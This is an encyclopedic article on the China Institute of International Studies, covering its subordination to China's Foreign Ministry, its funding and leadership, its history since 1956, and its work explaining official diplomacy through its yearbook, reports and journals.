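# The China Institute of International Studies: history, ties to the Foreign Ministry, and role

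## What the institute is and how the Foreign Ministry runs it

The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS, 中国国际问题研究院) is the research institute of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which is part of the State Council, the central government. It was founded in 1956 and is based in Beijing. Its staff study world politics and the world economy, write papers for officials, and publish a journal and a yearbook. They also take part in Track II dialogue, in which scholars and former officials from different countries discuss policy outside formal negotiations. Some of the institute's reports are *neibu* (internal) and stay inside the government.

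CIIS belongs to the ministry it advises, although the English term "think tank" usually suggests a body outside government that tries to persuade it. This makes it hard to tell how much the institute shapes China's foreign policy and how much it explains policy that others have already made. It is also hard to tell because much of the public record on CIIS comes from the institute, the ministry or Chinese state media.

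### Think tanks inside the state

CIIS is typical of Chinese think tanks in being under a ministry. *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, a 2002 survey by the American political scientist David Shambaugh, found that China had no independent think tank in international relations, although many claimed to be independent. Each was under a ministry of the State Council, a department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, or one of the general departments of the armed forces. Shambaugh named one possible exception, the China Society for Strategy and Management, which earned enough from consulting to support itself, but it still needed an official sponsor, as every Chinese think tank did.

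China took this arrangement from the Soviet Union, where research institutes also sat within ministries and served them. Institutes send reports up to their parent body and seldom share them with each other, so several may study the same question separately. Information can still move fast when someone wants it to. Shambaugh once gave a talk at a research centre of Xinhua, the state news agency. The next day, staff at another centre, which had ties to the military and state security, had a typed record of it, stamped as internal.

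That story also shows that these institutes do more than write analysis. Their staff collect information from the foreigners they meet, carry messages that officials would rather not deliver themselves, and try out ideas to see how other countries might react. Shambaugh nonetheless warned against dismissing the institutes as propaganda outlets. China's defence white paper of 2000 surprised many foreign readers with its harsh criticism of the United States, yet civilian and military think tanks had printed much the same criticism in their journals over the previous year. This is good evidence that the journals are worth reading for signs of coming policy, but weaker evidence that the think tanks influence it, because the analysts may simply have known which way their superiors were leaning.

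### The ties to the ministry

Administrative control is the best documented of the ties. The 2025 budget, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *外交部 2025 年部门预算* (2025), lists CIIS as one of nine units whose finances are part of the ministry's own, and elsewhere calls it a subordinate unit (部属单位). The final accounts for the same year, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *2025 年度外交部部门决算*, give its legal category as "public institution" (事业单位), a state body that provides a service and does not itself exercise government authority, such as a school, a hospital or a research institute. CIIS is one of the ministry's seven public institutions. The others include its archives, its university and the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse, where China receives foreign leaders.

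This category sets CIIS slightly apart from the ministry. The 2025 budget has a line for the running costs of administrative units and of public institutions that follow civil-service rules, and the archives are the only public institution listed there. CIIS therefore appears to be an ordinary public institution, with its own staff rules. The same document gives the ministry itself the duty of studying the international situation and proposing strategy to the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. So the ministry holds the formal right to advise the leadership, and CIIS contributes to that work as a subordinate body.

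None of these papers shows who picks the institute's research topics or who approves its conclusions. Because the ministry owns the institute, it is reasonable to infer that the ministry makes the final decision on both.

The Foreign Ministry's accounts only partly show how CIIS is funded. The ministry took in about 19.1 billion yuan in 2025, and the main tables combine CIIS with everything else. Under the heading of foreign-affairs administration, state funding for the basic running costs of public institutions came to 26.4 million yuan. This probably includes salaries and office costs at CIIS. If so, the institute's core grant was at most that amount, not counting pensions, housing and project money. The ministry also spent 2.7 million yuan on computer systems for its digital library, its archives and CIIS, including the institute's website.

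The ministry has not always been CIIS's only funder. Shambaugh reported that the ministry found new funds for CIIS in the years before 2002, and that the Ford Foundation, an American charity, also helped significantly.

A third tie is the choice of president. Former ambassadors typically lead the institute, according to Lingua Sinica, a research site on Chinese media and political language. Yang Chengxu, a former ambassador, was president from 1993 until he retired in March 2002. His successor, Song Mingjiang, had been ambassador to the European Union.

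The current president, Chen Bo, followed the same path. Chen was China's ambassador to Serbia for four and a half years and paid a farewell call on the Serbian foreign minister on 1 August 2023 (Serbia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister Dacic receives a farewell call from Ambassador*, 2023). As president of CIIS, Chen received a later Serbian foreign minister who was visiting China (Government of Serbia, *Strengthening relations between Serbia China continues*). *National Assembly Deputy Speaker Marina Ragus with China Institute of International Studies* (Serbia's National Assembly, 2025) records that Chen led a CIIS delegation to Belgrade in October 2025 and is also secretary-general of the institute's centre for Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy, China's official foreign-policy doctrine. Chen was still president on 29 July 2026, when the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, reported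 on the launch of the institute's yearbook (Wang and Li, *CIIS unveils annual diplomatic blue book*, 2026). Some out-of-date reference works still list Su Ge, an earlier president, as the incumbent.

The pattern of former ambassadors leading the institute is well documented, and it is safe to infer that the ministry selects them. The effect on the institute's influence is less clear. Ambassadors spend their careers carrying out instructions, which does little to encourage open dissent. But they also know the people who make decisions, and Shambaugh found that a director's personal connections could help a think tank's work bypass the normal bureaucratic channels. He credited much of CIIS's rise in the late 1990s to Yang, and praised Yang's entrepreneurial skill abroad and "internal policy conformity" at home. By that account, policymakers listened to the institute partly because they could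 rely on its president to follow official policy.

Diplomats also rotate through the staff, though the evidence for this is older. Shambaugh wrote in 2002 that new staff constantly arrived on assignment from the ministry, along with young graduates of Peking University and researchers with American doctorates. In 2013 the institute still described its researchers as mainly senior diplomats and prominent scholars, which suggests that the practice continued. The number of diplomats serving there today and the length of their assignments are not public.

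Rotating diplomats through the institute plausibly makes its papers both more useful to officials and less critical of them, though neither effect has been measured. A diplomat who has just left an embassy or a ministry desk knows what officials are worrying about, but also expects to go back and so has little reason to embarrass future superiors.

For most of its history, these ties gave CIIS access to officials but little influence over them. According to Shambaugh, the ministry did not take its own institute very seriously because officials assumed they already knew everything worth knowing. That changed only in the second half of the 1990s.

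### Departments, centres and affiliated bodies

CIIS has described its purpose in nearly the same words for decades. A brochure from 2000 gave its focus as medium and long-term issues of strategic importance. Almost the same phrase appears in the CIIS entry in *The Statesman's Yearbook* (edited by Heath-Brown, 2015) and in a profile from about April 2019 on the website of the Belt and Road Studies Network (BRSN), a group of think tanks that study China's overseas infrastructure programme. The BRSN profile adds that the institute also makes policy recommendations on major events and pressing issues.

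The departments have changed more than the mission. Both of the lists below have eight, but they are not the same eight.

| 2013 | 2019 |
|---|---|
| Global Strategy | International and Strategic Studies |
| Information and Contingencies Analysis | (no equivalent) |
| American Studies | American Studies |
| Asia-Pacific Security and Cooperation | Asia-Pacific Studies |
| EU Studies | European Studies |
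| Developing Countries Studies | Developing Countries Studies |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Studies | European-Central Asian Studies |
| World Economy and Development Studies | World Economy and Development Studies |
| (no equivalent) | Latin America and Caribbean Studies |

Most of the changes are only in name. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a security and economic grouping of China, Russia and several Central Asian states, so the department named after it probably became the one for Europe and Central Asia. Two changes look more substantial. By 2019, the unit for information and contingencies, whose name suggests quick analysis of crises, was gone, and Latin America had gained its own department.

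Alongside its departments, the institute has research centres for particular themes. In 2013 they covered the European Union, the Middle East, the South Pacific, energy strategy, security on China's borders, and the world economy. The institute added a centre for the Belt and Road Initiative in July 2014. According to BRSN, its tasks are research, exchanges with think tanks in the countries along the route, and public diplomacy. These tasks suggest that much of the institute's work is directed at foreigners. A centre for Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy followed in July 2020.

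Four further bodies are affiliated with the institute:

- The China National Committee for Pacific Economic Cooperation represents China in a forum of officials, businesspeople and academics from around the Pacific.
- The China committee of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) belongs to a regional network of institutes that holds Track II talks on security.
- The academic exchange foundation supports international studies and came to CIIS with its 1998 merger with a State Council research centre.
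- The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association deals with weapons policy and, more recently, with artificial intelligence.

The first two give CIIS a seat in international organisations. According to the ministry's budget, a ministry department approves most of the dues the ministry pays to such organisations, and an embassy or mission makes the payment. CIIS does both for CSCAP and for the "Pacific international organisation", presumably the economic forum. This is consistent with Shambaugh's account that the ministry had designated CIIS as its key body for Track II exchanges. Paying dues is a minor task, but it is one of the few cases in which a public document shows the institute acting on the ministry's behalf.

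The foundation is harder to identify. *Original Source*, a short profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a China Foundation for International Studies that runs a website on foreign affairs and is led by Lan Lijun, a former ambassador to Indonesia, Canada and Sweden. The name suggests that this is the CIIS affiliate, but CSIS dates it to 1999, a year after CIIS is supposed to have inherited it. Perhaps it registered again under a new name.

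### How CIIS compares with other institutes

Several other institutions do related work. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a larger Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) belongs to the Shanghai city government. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is a state academy with the rank of a ministry. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) is, like CIIS, an arm of the Foreign Ministry.

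The table's staff figures for CICIR, SIIS and CASS come from Shambaugh and are about 25 years old, so they give a sense of scale but may not be current. The CIIS figure comes from a Lingua Sinica profile written after July 2020. An older estimate for CIIS was about 100 staff.

| Institute | Parent body | Size | Main task | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIIS | Foreign Ministry | About 200 staff (after July 2020) | Medium and long-term policy research; Track II dialogue | The ministry; foreign scholars and diplomats |
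| CICIR | Ministry of State Security and the Party's central foreign-affairs office | More than 400 staff (about 2000) | Current intelligence and quick analysis | Senior Party leaders |
| SIIS | Shanghai city government | About 80 full-time staff (2000) | Policy research and advice | Central and Shanghai governments |
| CASS | State Council | More than 4,000 staff in all fields (1999) | Scholarship | Other scholars and the educated public |
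| CPIFA | Foreign Ministry | 46.3 million yuan of state-funded spending assessed for 2025 | Hosting former leaders and diplomats | Foreign political figures |

CICIR is CIIS's closest rival. Shambaugh described much of CICIR's work as briefings for particular meetings, covering who the foreign visitor is, what is happening in the visitor's country, and what the visitor has said about Taiwan. He thought that CICIR was losing ground around 2000 while CIIS gained. Part of the reason was that the Foreign Ministry was becoming more dominant in foreign policy, which raised the standing of its institute.

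This is consistent with a 2006 ranking that put CIIS among the top five Chinese think tanks and CICIR sixth. The US government's Open Source Center (OSC) cited the ranking in a profile of CICIR from around 2011. But the top five also included CASS, where most researchers do not try to influence policy, so the ranking probably reflects prestige as much as influence.

The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) shows that distance from Beijing can be useful. Shambaugh found its researchers more candid than their colleagues in the capital and more willing to propose ideas that departed from the standard line. They also had a direct channel to Jiang Zemin, China's leader at the time, who had taken briefings from them as mayor of Shanghai. SIIS's 2025 accounts, *上海国际问题研究院 2025 年度部门决算*, still give its job as advising both the central government and the city. It depends on public money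 as much as a ministry institute might. Its 2026 budget, *2026年部门预算编制说明*, forecasts an income of 64.5 million yuan, 87% of it from the state.

Like CIIS, CPIFA belongs to the Foreign Ministry, but it is not really a think tank. It was founded in December 1949, when few countries recognised the new People's Republic, and at first it kept up informal contact with those that did not. It now mostly receives retired politicians and ambassadors. It is legally closer to the ministry than CIIS is, because it counts as an administrative unit.

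The ministry also gets research from other sources, so CIIS has to compete for its attention. The ministry has its own policy planning department, and it gives outside bodies a role in policy research through a scheme of "key cooperative" institutes. The 2025 to 2027 round includes universities such as Fudan in Shanghai. The ministry's university, China Foreign Affairs University, is meant to contribute as well. According to the ministry, the university planned at least five think-tank projects for 2025 but started four, because its staff had no more suitable topics.

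## Founding, closure and revival, 1956 to 2014

Sources differ on who founded CIIS and which body it first belonged to. They agree more closely that it then operated for a decade, closed for a long period and recovered slowly. Its standing then rose quickly at the end of the 1990s.

### Two accounts of the founding

Shambaugh traces the institute to Mao Zedong. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a secret speech, and upheavals in Poland and Hungary followed. Shambaugh writes that these events shocked Mao, whose advisers had failed to predict them, and that he therefore ordered Premier Zhou Enlai to set up an Institute of International Relations under the Foreign Ministry.

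In the other account, Zhang Wentian, the executive vice foreign minister, proposed the institute and the State Council approved it. It opened on 24 November 1956 as part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, then left the academy in 1958 and became simply the Institute of International Relations. Lingua Sinica's *China Institute of International Studies* also places the institute under the academy at first and dates the change of name to 1958. This may not be independent confirmation, since the institute has published much the same chronology on its own website.

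The two accounts of who had the idea are easy to reconcile. Zhou headed the State Council and was also foreign minister until 1958. Mao could have given the order to Zhou, who then asked Zhang for a plan that the State Council approved. The timing is tight, though, because the Hungarian uprising began on 23 October, only a month before the institute opened. Zhang may already have had a plan that the uprising sped up, but this is a guess.

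The disagreement about the parent body is harder to resolve, because Shambaugh puts the institute under the ministry from the beginning. The academy version seems more likely because it has exact dates and fits the Soviet model that China was copying. The Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) in Moscow, which belonged to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, also dates its founding to 1956. Shambaugh covers the Chinese founding in two sentences and may have conflated two years. His only footnote in that paragraph, to a history published by CASS in 2000, comes after a later sentence about other institutes, so the source of the story about Mao is unclear.

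If Shambaugh is right, Mao wanted the institute because existing advice had failed, so its original purpose was to inform policy. Zhang's proposal is less clear evidence of motive. Either way, leaving the academy probably changed the institute's future. The academy's social science department became the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 1977, and if the institute had stayed there, it might well have ended up doing mainly scholarship.

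### The polemics against Moscow

The institute's best-known work in its first decade was on the "Nine Letters", part of the Chinese Communist Party's quarrel with its Soviet counterpart over ideology and over who should lead the Communist world. According to Shambaugh, the institute played a key part in coordinating the drafting of the letters, which he describes as the start of the polemics between the two countries.

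He seems to mean the texts usually called the Nine Commentaries, which replied to an open letter from the Soviet party's Central Committee. They appeared in 1963 and 1964, when the quarrel was already several years old. According to other histories, the institute had a smaller part, helping with the drafting. It is unclear from either version whether the institute's researchers wrote the arguments or did lesser work, such as looking up quotations.

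Whichever it was, the Party leadership had already chosen to confront Moscow, and the institute helped make the case. This was normal for the time. *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, an article by the American analysts Glaser and Saunders published alongside Shambaugh's survey in 2002, reports that officials checked research against the political line and that dissenting views rarely got into print. It also cites a former Foreign Ministry official who thought much of the institutes' research was irrelevant and had little effect on policy.

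The polemics show that the leadership trusted the institute with an important task, but they are poor evidence that it influenced policy. Chinese analysts continued to write in support of government decisions after the quarrel ended. Shambaugh found that they spent much of the 1980s debating imperialism, partly to give a theoretical justification for steps the government had taken for practical reasons.

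The institute was also losing its near monopoly. The Party's International Liaison Department, which handles relations with foreign parties, opened an institute on Africa and Asia in 1961 and two more, on the Soviet bloc and Latin America, in 1963. The Foreign Ministry itself set up separate institutes on India and international law that year.

### Closure and a slow reopening

The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and state, began in 1966 and stopped this work. Shambaugh writes that every international relations institute and university closed, and that the Foreign Ministry practically ceased to function. The authorities sent staff to "May 7th cadre schools", rural camps where officials did farm work and political study.

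CICIR was apparently the only partial exception. It sent its people to the countryside in stages so that a core group could keep working, and by 1969 it was fully staffed again. Shambaugh reports that its analysts helped the leadership understand the change in American policy towards China and prepare for the visits of Henry Kissinger and President Richard Nixon. The Foreign Ministry's institute, which later became CICIR's rival, was closed during this period, which saw the most important shift in Chinese foreign policy since the break with Moscow.

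Nixon's visit in 1972 also led to the institute's revival. Zhou gave instructions to re-establish it to meet the needs of Chinese diplomacy, and in January 1973 the ministry appointed Zhang Mingyang and four others to prepare the reopening. Their preparatory group lasted until 1977, when a regular leadership team replaced it. Shambaugh writes that most of the staff were still in the countryside and that the institute lay dormant until 1978, which probably explains why preparations continued for four years after it had officially reopened.

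In 1979 the ministry formally defined the institute's mission as medium- and long-term research on strategy and policy. This distinguished its work from that of CICIR, which concentrated on current intelligence. The institute has kept this mission even though officials dealing with a crisis or a visit need an answer that week and can easily put aside a paper about the next ten years.

Sources also disagree about when the institute adopted its present English name. Shambaugh says the ministry adopted it in 1973 to avoid confusion with CICIR, whose name also contained the words "international relations". Lingua Sinica dates it to December 1986. Most likely the name changed twice, with "International Studies" replacing "International Relations" in 1973 and "China" being added in 1986.

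| From | Chinese name | English name |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 中国科学院国际关系研究所 | Institute of International Relations of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 1958 | 国际关系研究所 | Institute of International Relations |
| 1973 | 国际问题研究所 | Institute of International Studies |
| 1986 | 中国国际问题研究所 | China Institute of International Studies |
| 2014 | 中国国际问题研究院 | China Institute of International Studies |

### The rise of 1998 to 2002

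By the late 1990s Chinese diplomats needed more help than before. One former diplomat told Glaser and Saunders that the job had once meant memorising and repeating the two phrases that defined current policy, but that diplomats now had to know about everything. China was joining more international organisations, and subjects such as arms control and trade law called for specialists.

CIIS was in a better position to supply them after 1998, when a reorganisation of the State Council merged the council's own international studies centre into the institute. Shambaugh lists that centre among the once-influential think tanks that had since disappeared. CIIS took the centre's best staff, which he thought strengthened the institute's analysis. The institute also sent its young recruits abroad for training and had exchange arrangements with the University of Denver and George Washington University.

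Shambaugh gives several other reasons for the rise, including new money from the ministry and the Ford Foundation, and above all the presidency of Yang Chengxu. He may overstate Yang's part, since Yang took over in 1993 and Shambaugh places the change in the ministry's attitude in the five years before 2002. A good president may need several years to make a difference, but the merger and the money fit the timing better, and both depended on decisions made above the institute.

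The last reason is CICIR's decline, which Shambaugh dates from the mid-1990s. CICIR had not found equally good replacements for senior analysts who had retired or died. Some of its best younger people, including Yan Xuetong and Chu Shulong, had left, and many others were trying to leave. It had also lacked a patron among the top leaders since Li Peng, the former premier. Shambaugh suggests that disappointment with CICIR in the Foreign Ministry, and perhaps among senior leaders, may have helped CIIS.

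Despite this decline, Glaser and Saunders, writing at the same time, still called CICIR the largest and best-funded institute. It had direct channels to every member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, and was the only institute known to send the leadership a daily foreign intelligence brief. Nine years later, the Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011) still described it as one of China's most influential think tanks. CIIS gained ground on CICIR, but there is little sign that it took over its rival's access to the top leaders.

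### How much influence the institute had

Shambaugh's judgement that the ministry had long neglected its own institute is the most direct one available on the institute's early influence, but he cites no document for it. For his survey as a whole, he relied on his own contact with the institutes since the early 1980s and on a catalogue of them that a Chinese scholar published in 2000. His judgement is therefore good evidence of the institute's reputation among people who dealt with it, but weaker evidence of what the ministry did with its papers.

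Shambaugh warned that the policy influence of Chinese think tanks is "difficult to assess" and that its indicators are hard to measure. The internal reports are secret, and a policy that matches an institute's advice may have originated elsewhere. Interviews are of limited help because analysts have an interest in saying that important people read their work.

Glaser and Saunders tried to get round this by asking where an analyst's influence might come from. They identified four sources:

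- **Position:** where the analyst's institute sits in the bureaucracy, and what it can see and send.
- **Expertise:** what the analyst knows about a region or a technical subject.
- **Personal ties:** whom the analyst knows among policymakers.
- **Experience:** where the analyst has worked, studied or travelled.

CIIS's greatest strength was its position close to the Foreign Ministry. Its analysts regularly read diplomatic cables, presidential letters and reports of summit meetings, which university professors did not see. The ministry asked CIIS directly for reports, which officials there presumably read. CIIS also sent some of its staff to serve in embassies, where they took part directly in policy and could make useful contacts. The former diplomats on its staff also had experience and personal ties.

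The institute's expertise was less certain, and the ministry sometimes commissioned papers from professors when it judged that they knew a subject better than CIIS researchers. One official told Glaser and Saunders that his department preferred a few trusted academics to the "generalists" at the ministry's own institutes. This complaint dates from the same years as the institute's rise, which complicates that account. It also suggests that belonging to the ministry gave the institute access to officials but did not ensure that they valued its work.

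This kind of influence could be personal, as it was for Su Ge, a specialist on the United States who was influential before joining CIIS. In 1995 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, set up a study group on the American Congress, and Su became its head. Jiang reportedly also praised Su's book on American policy towards Taiwan. Su was then at the Foreign Affairs College, the ministry's university, and later moved to CIIS as deputy director, partly in the hope of reviving its research on the United States and Taiwan. Glaser and Saunders expected Su's work to remain influential wherever Su was employed.

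They concluded that CIIS did the most policy-relevant research of any civilian institute in China, but that its influence "rarely extends beyond the MFA" (the Foreign Ministry). This is compatible with Shambaugh's account of a rising institute, since CIIS had started from a low point. By 2002 the ministry was listening to CIIS more than it used to, but the leaders above the ministry got most of their advice elsewhere.

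### From institute to academy, 2014

The institute received its next formal promotion in 2014, according to Chinese state media. In June, the office of the commission that controls the structure of Party and state bodies approved changing the end of the institute's Chinese name from 研究所 (*yanjiusuo*, institute) to 研究院 (*yanjiuyuan*, academy). A *yuan* is usually larger or grander than a *suo* and may contain several of them. Zhang Yesui, the ministry's Party secretary, announced the decision at a ceremony on 29 July, and Yang Jiechi, the state councillor responsible for foreign affairs, unveiled the new plaque.

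Judging by the guests, the government seems to have wanted to raise the institute's standing, but CIIS was also partly catching up with CICIR, which was still a *yanjiusuo* in Shambaugh's 2002 survey and already a *yanjiuyuan* in the Open Source Center's 2011 profile. The two had similar reputations abroad by then. The 2014 Global Go To Think Tank Index, a yearly ranking, put CIIS 36th in the world and CICIR 40th, according to a Peking University institute that was also on the list (IISS, PKU (2015)).

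Practical effects are harder to find. Five years later, BRSN (2019) recorded the same mission, and the number of departments had not changed. Later staff estimates are higher, but they may not cover the same people. The institute's English-language journal, *China International Studies*, got a new design and colour printing in 2015. The Foreign Ministry kept its authority over the journal. NCPSSD's *中国国际问题研究*, an entry in a Chinese social science periodicals database, still lists the ministry as the supervising body and CIIS as the publisher under it.

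## Explaining Chinese diplomacy at home and abroad

Most of CIIS's public work explains China's foreign policy. The institute publishes a yearbook, two journals and long reports on President Xi Jinping's international initiatives. It also hosts the foreign minister's year-end speech and a centre that studies Xi's foreign-policy doctrine. Readers can compare much of this output with official statements to see what the institute adds and who spoke first.

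### The blue book

The yearbook's full title is the *CIIS Blue Book on International Situation and China's Foreign Affairs*. It first came out in Chinese in 2006 and has had an English edition since 2009. Wang and Li, who covered the launch of the 2025/2026 edition on 29 July 2026 for the *Global Times*, say the book is intended for Chinese readers who want to understand the world and foreigners who want to understand Chinese policy. The first part reviews world politics, economics and security, and the second sets out China's policies and its relations with other countries.

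Much of the book's account of 2025 was already public. Foreign Minister Wang Yi (2025), in *Opening up New Horizons for Major-Country Diplomacy with Chinese Characteristics*, had given a very similar account in a speech seven months before the book's launch. The book's description of how China treats other countries goes back at least to Xi's report to the 2017 Party congress, which the China Institute of International Studies (2026) quoted in a separate report in June 2026.

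| Topic | Blue book, in Wang and Li's summary | Earlier official wording |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | "new and old contradictions intensified" | "old and new problems intensified" (Wang Yi, 2025) |
| War | "Local wars and conflicts flared up one after another" | "local wars and cross-border conflicts flared up", with a frequency not seen since 1945 (Wang Yi, 2025) |
| Relations with other countries | "dialogue over confrontation and partnerships instead of alliances" | "communication, not confrontation, and with partnership, not alliance" (Xi, 2017) |

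These are English versions of Chinese texts, so small differences mean little. "Contradictions" and "problems" may well translate the same Chinese word.

The book seems gloomier than the minister. In Wang and Li's summary, it warns of a real risk that the world will slide back to "the law of the jungle", whereas Wang Yi said that hegemonism was finding no support and that a multipolar world was emerging. But he also spoke of serious setbacks to globalisation, so this looks like a difference of emphasis. The individual chapters may contain analysis that a newspaper summary leaves out, but on the main points the blue book mostly presents the official position at greater length and in more organised form.

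Turkey's ambassador, Selçuk Ünal, spoke at the launch about the need for countries to cooperate. In an interview with the *Global Times*, Nigeria's ambassador, Abdulrahman Bello Dambazau, praised China's record on poverty and its support for African development.

### The minister's year-end speech

Wang Yi gave that speech in Beijing on 30 December 2025, at the Symposium on the International Situation and China's Foreign Relations. *China's diplomacy to blaze new trails* (Zhang, 2025), a report for the state-run *China Daily*, describes the symposium as annual. CIIS hosted it, according to the ministry's account, *Wang Yi Attends the Symposium on the International Situation* (2025).

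In the speech, Wang Yi reviewed the year and set out seven priorities for 2026, including a new approach to relations between major powers and closer ties with neighbouring countries. He called China an "anchor for stability" in a troubled world and the "main engine" of global development, and said that it had contributed around 30% of world economic growth. CIIS's visible contribution to the minister's policy statement was to bring together an audience for it.

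Some of that audience then helped spread the message. The Chinese-language *Global Times* interviewed six scholars at the symposium, all from institutions other than CIIS. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University said the minister's images, such as the anchor and the engine, described China's role precisely. He credited China's diplomatic success to the same five things the minister had, in the same order: Xi's personal diplomacy, Xi's doctrine, the Party's centralised leadership, public support and the moral high ground.

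Wu Xinbo of Fudan University went further, predicting that Taiwan would matter more in China's relations with the United States in 2026, after a year in which trade had dominated. He also suggested that China should seek a new understanding with Washington on the island. A Party-owned newspaper chose which remarks to print, and the scholars may have been franker in the sessions that followed the opening ceremony.

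The 2026 symposium had apparently not taken place by early December. 中国军网's *2026年12月4日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (2026), a transcript of the ministry's 4 December briefing published on a Chinese military news site, includes announcements of visits by Poland's prime minister and Germany's foreign minister but nothing about the symposium. The event is usually held later in the month. In 2021, for example, it was on 20 December, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends and Addresses the Symposium on the International Situation* (2021).

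### The centre for Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy

The Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy Studies Center opened in Beijing on 20 July 2020. According to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy research center inaugurated* (2020), the Foreign Ministry established it with CIIS's support to coordinate resources across the country for studying, explaining and introducing the doctrine.

The doctrine's best-known idea is that countries should build a "community with a shared future" for humanity. At the opening, Wang Yi (2020), in *Study and Implement Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy Conscientiously*, presented the doctrine as a development of Marxism, traditional Chinese culture and earlier Chinese diplomacy, and as an improvement on existing theories of international relations. He called on researchers and diplomats to study the doctrine more deeply, tell foreign governments, parties, think tanks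 and media about it, and apply it in practice. Applying it included "intellectual support" for dealing with diplomatic problems, which leaves some room for policy advice. But he had already declared the doctrine scientific and advanced, so researchers at the centre could hardly conclude otherwise.

The centre and the institute share leaders. In March 2021 Xu Bu was president of CIIS, secretary of its Party committee and director of the centre, according to Tongji University's *CIIS President Xu Bu gives a lecture* (2021). Chen Bo, the current president of CIIS, is the centre's secretary-general, which may be another translation of "director". The centre also includes outside scholars such as Wu Xinbo, who became a fellow when it opened, according to Fudan University's *Professor Wu Xinbo Appointed to the Distinguished Research Fellow Membership* (2020).

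The Party's Publicity Department, also known in English as the Central Propaganda Department, is involved in this work too. In June 2021 CIIS and the centre launched a website in Chinese and English with a state internet publisher. The department and the ministry provided guidance, according to *China's Diplomacy in the New Era website launched* (2021), a report by China's international state broadcaster, CGTN. CGTN describes the site as an official platform to "introduce and popularize" the doctrine.

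Wang Yi returned to the centre on 9 December 2025, when the authorities issued a new edition of the official study guide to the doctrine. In his speech, *Upholding the Scientific Guidance of Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy* (2025), he told diplomats, theorists and propaganda officials that the event was both a seminar and a "mobilization and deployment meeting". A fuller translation, Tracking People's Daily's *Wang Yi's Big Speech on Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy*, shows that he asked think-tank scholars for "systematic research and theoretical interpretation", and asked the centre to publish more books, start a specialised theory journal and do more publicity abroad. He also praised the centre's growing policy influence, but gave no example of a policy it had changed.

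The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued in *Foreign Generals Nod to Xi's Ideas* (2020) that "Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy" was largely a phrase for use inside the Party, and had more to do with strengthening Xi's power than with explaining China to foreigners. It noted that Wang Yi gave Xinhua a long interview on relations with the United States within weeks of opening the centre and never used the phrase.

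That evidence is weaker now. Wang Yi used the phrase more than once in his December 2025 symposium speech, which the ministry released in English. The centre's website and its orders to publicise the doctrine abroad also suggest that foreigners are part of the intended audience. But publicity aimed at foreigners can also serve a purpose at home. The China Media Project described a July 2020 round table where military officers from 29 foreign countries discussed a book by Xi. Chinese media quoted a Bangladeshi general praising slogans that Party members use to show loyalty to Xi. In the group's view, the main purpose was apparently to show a Chinese audience that foreigners accepted Xi's ideas.

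Chinascope's *"Xi Jinping Research Center for Diplomatic Thought" Deviates From Deng's Diplomatic Principal* reports a different criticism, taken from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Overseas experts reportedly saw the centre as a formal break with former leader Deng Xiaoping's advice that China should hide its strength and bide its time. In their view, China was now promoting a more combative style, often called "wolf warrior" diplomacy. The opening of a research centre is weak evidence for this. It shows that the leadership wanted a doctrine under Xi's name, but such a doctrine could accompany either a quiet or a combative foreign policy.

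### Reports on Xi's global initiatives

CIIS also writes reports on particular parts of the doctrine. Xi has proposed four "global initiatives", on development, security, civilization and governance. The Global Civilization Initiative, proposed in March 2023, calls for respect for different civilizations and more exchanges between them. On 10 June 2026 the institute released *China's Actions for Advancing Global Dialogue Among Civilizations*, a report of more than 120 pages on what China has done to promote the initiative.

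CIIS released the report on the second International Day for Dialogue among Civilizations, which the UN General Assembly had created in 2024 on a proposal from China and 82 other countries. Wang Yi had spoken at a celebration of the day two days earlier (*Remarks by H.E. Wang Yi*, 2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs also posted a summary of the report on its website, titled *China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) Releases Report on China's Actions* (2026).

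In the preface, CIIS thanks the ministry for its "strong support" in drafting and refining the text. In the introduction, it traces the initiative through Xi's speeches, from one at UNESCO in 2014 to the proposal in 2023, and credits him with "great foresight". Later chapters cover China's work at the United Nations, with individual regions, and through groupings such as BRICS. The report is useful because it describes many scattered activities in one place. But it covers the ministry's own work and was written with the ministry's help, so it is not an independent assessment of whether the initiative has achieved anything.

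The institute's recommendations are addressed to others. Zhang (2026), again in *China Daily*, quotes its advice that all parties should "uphold respect for the diversity of civilizations", which repeats the first point of Xi's initiative. Zhang attributes the advice to "a Chinese think tank report", which makes the report sound more independent than the preface suggests. This apparent independence may be part of the institute's value to the ministry, since foreign readers may give more weight to a favourable account from a think tank than from a government department.

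### The journals and Track II dialogue

The institute publishes *Guoji wenti yanjiu* (International Studies) in Chinese and *China International Studies* in English. The Chinese journal is mainly useful to Chinese scholars and officials, while the English one presents Chinese arguments to foreign specialists.

The civilizations report shows how a journal can support official policy. One of its footnotes cites an article by Z. B. Zhu on the origins, meaning and practice of the Global Civilization Initiative, from the fifth issue of *International Studies* in 2023. Xi had announced the initiative that March, so the journal published an academic explanation within the year, which the institute could later cite as scholarship. One article is little evidence about the journal as a whole, however, and there may be more room for argument on subjects where the leadership has not yet taken a position.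 Wang Yi's request for a new journal devoted to theory also suggests that he did not think the existing ones filled that role.

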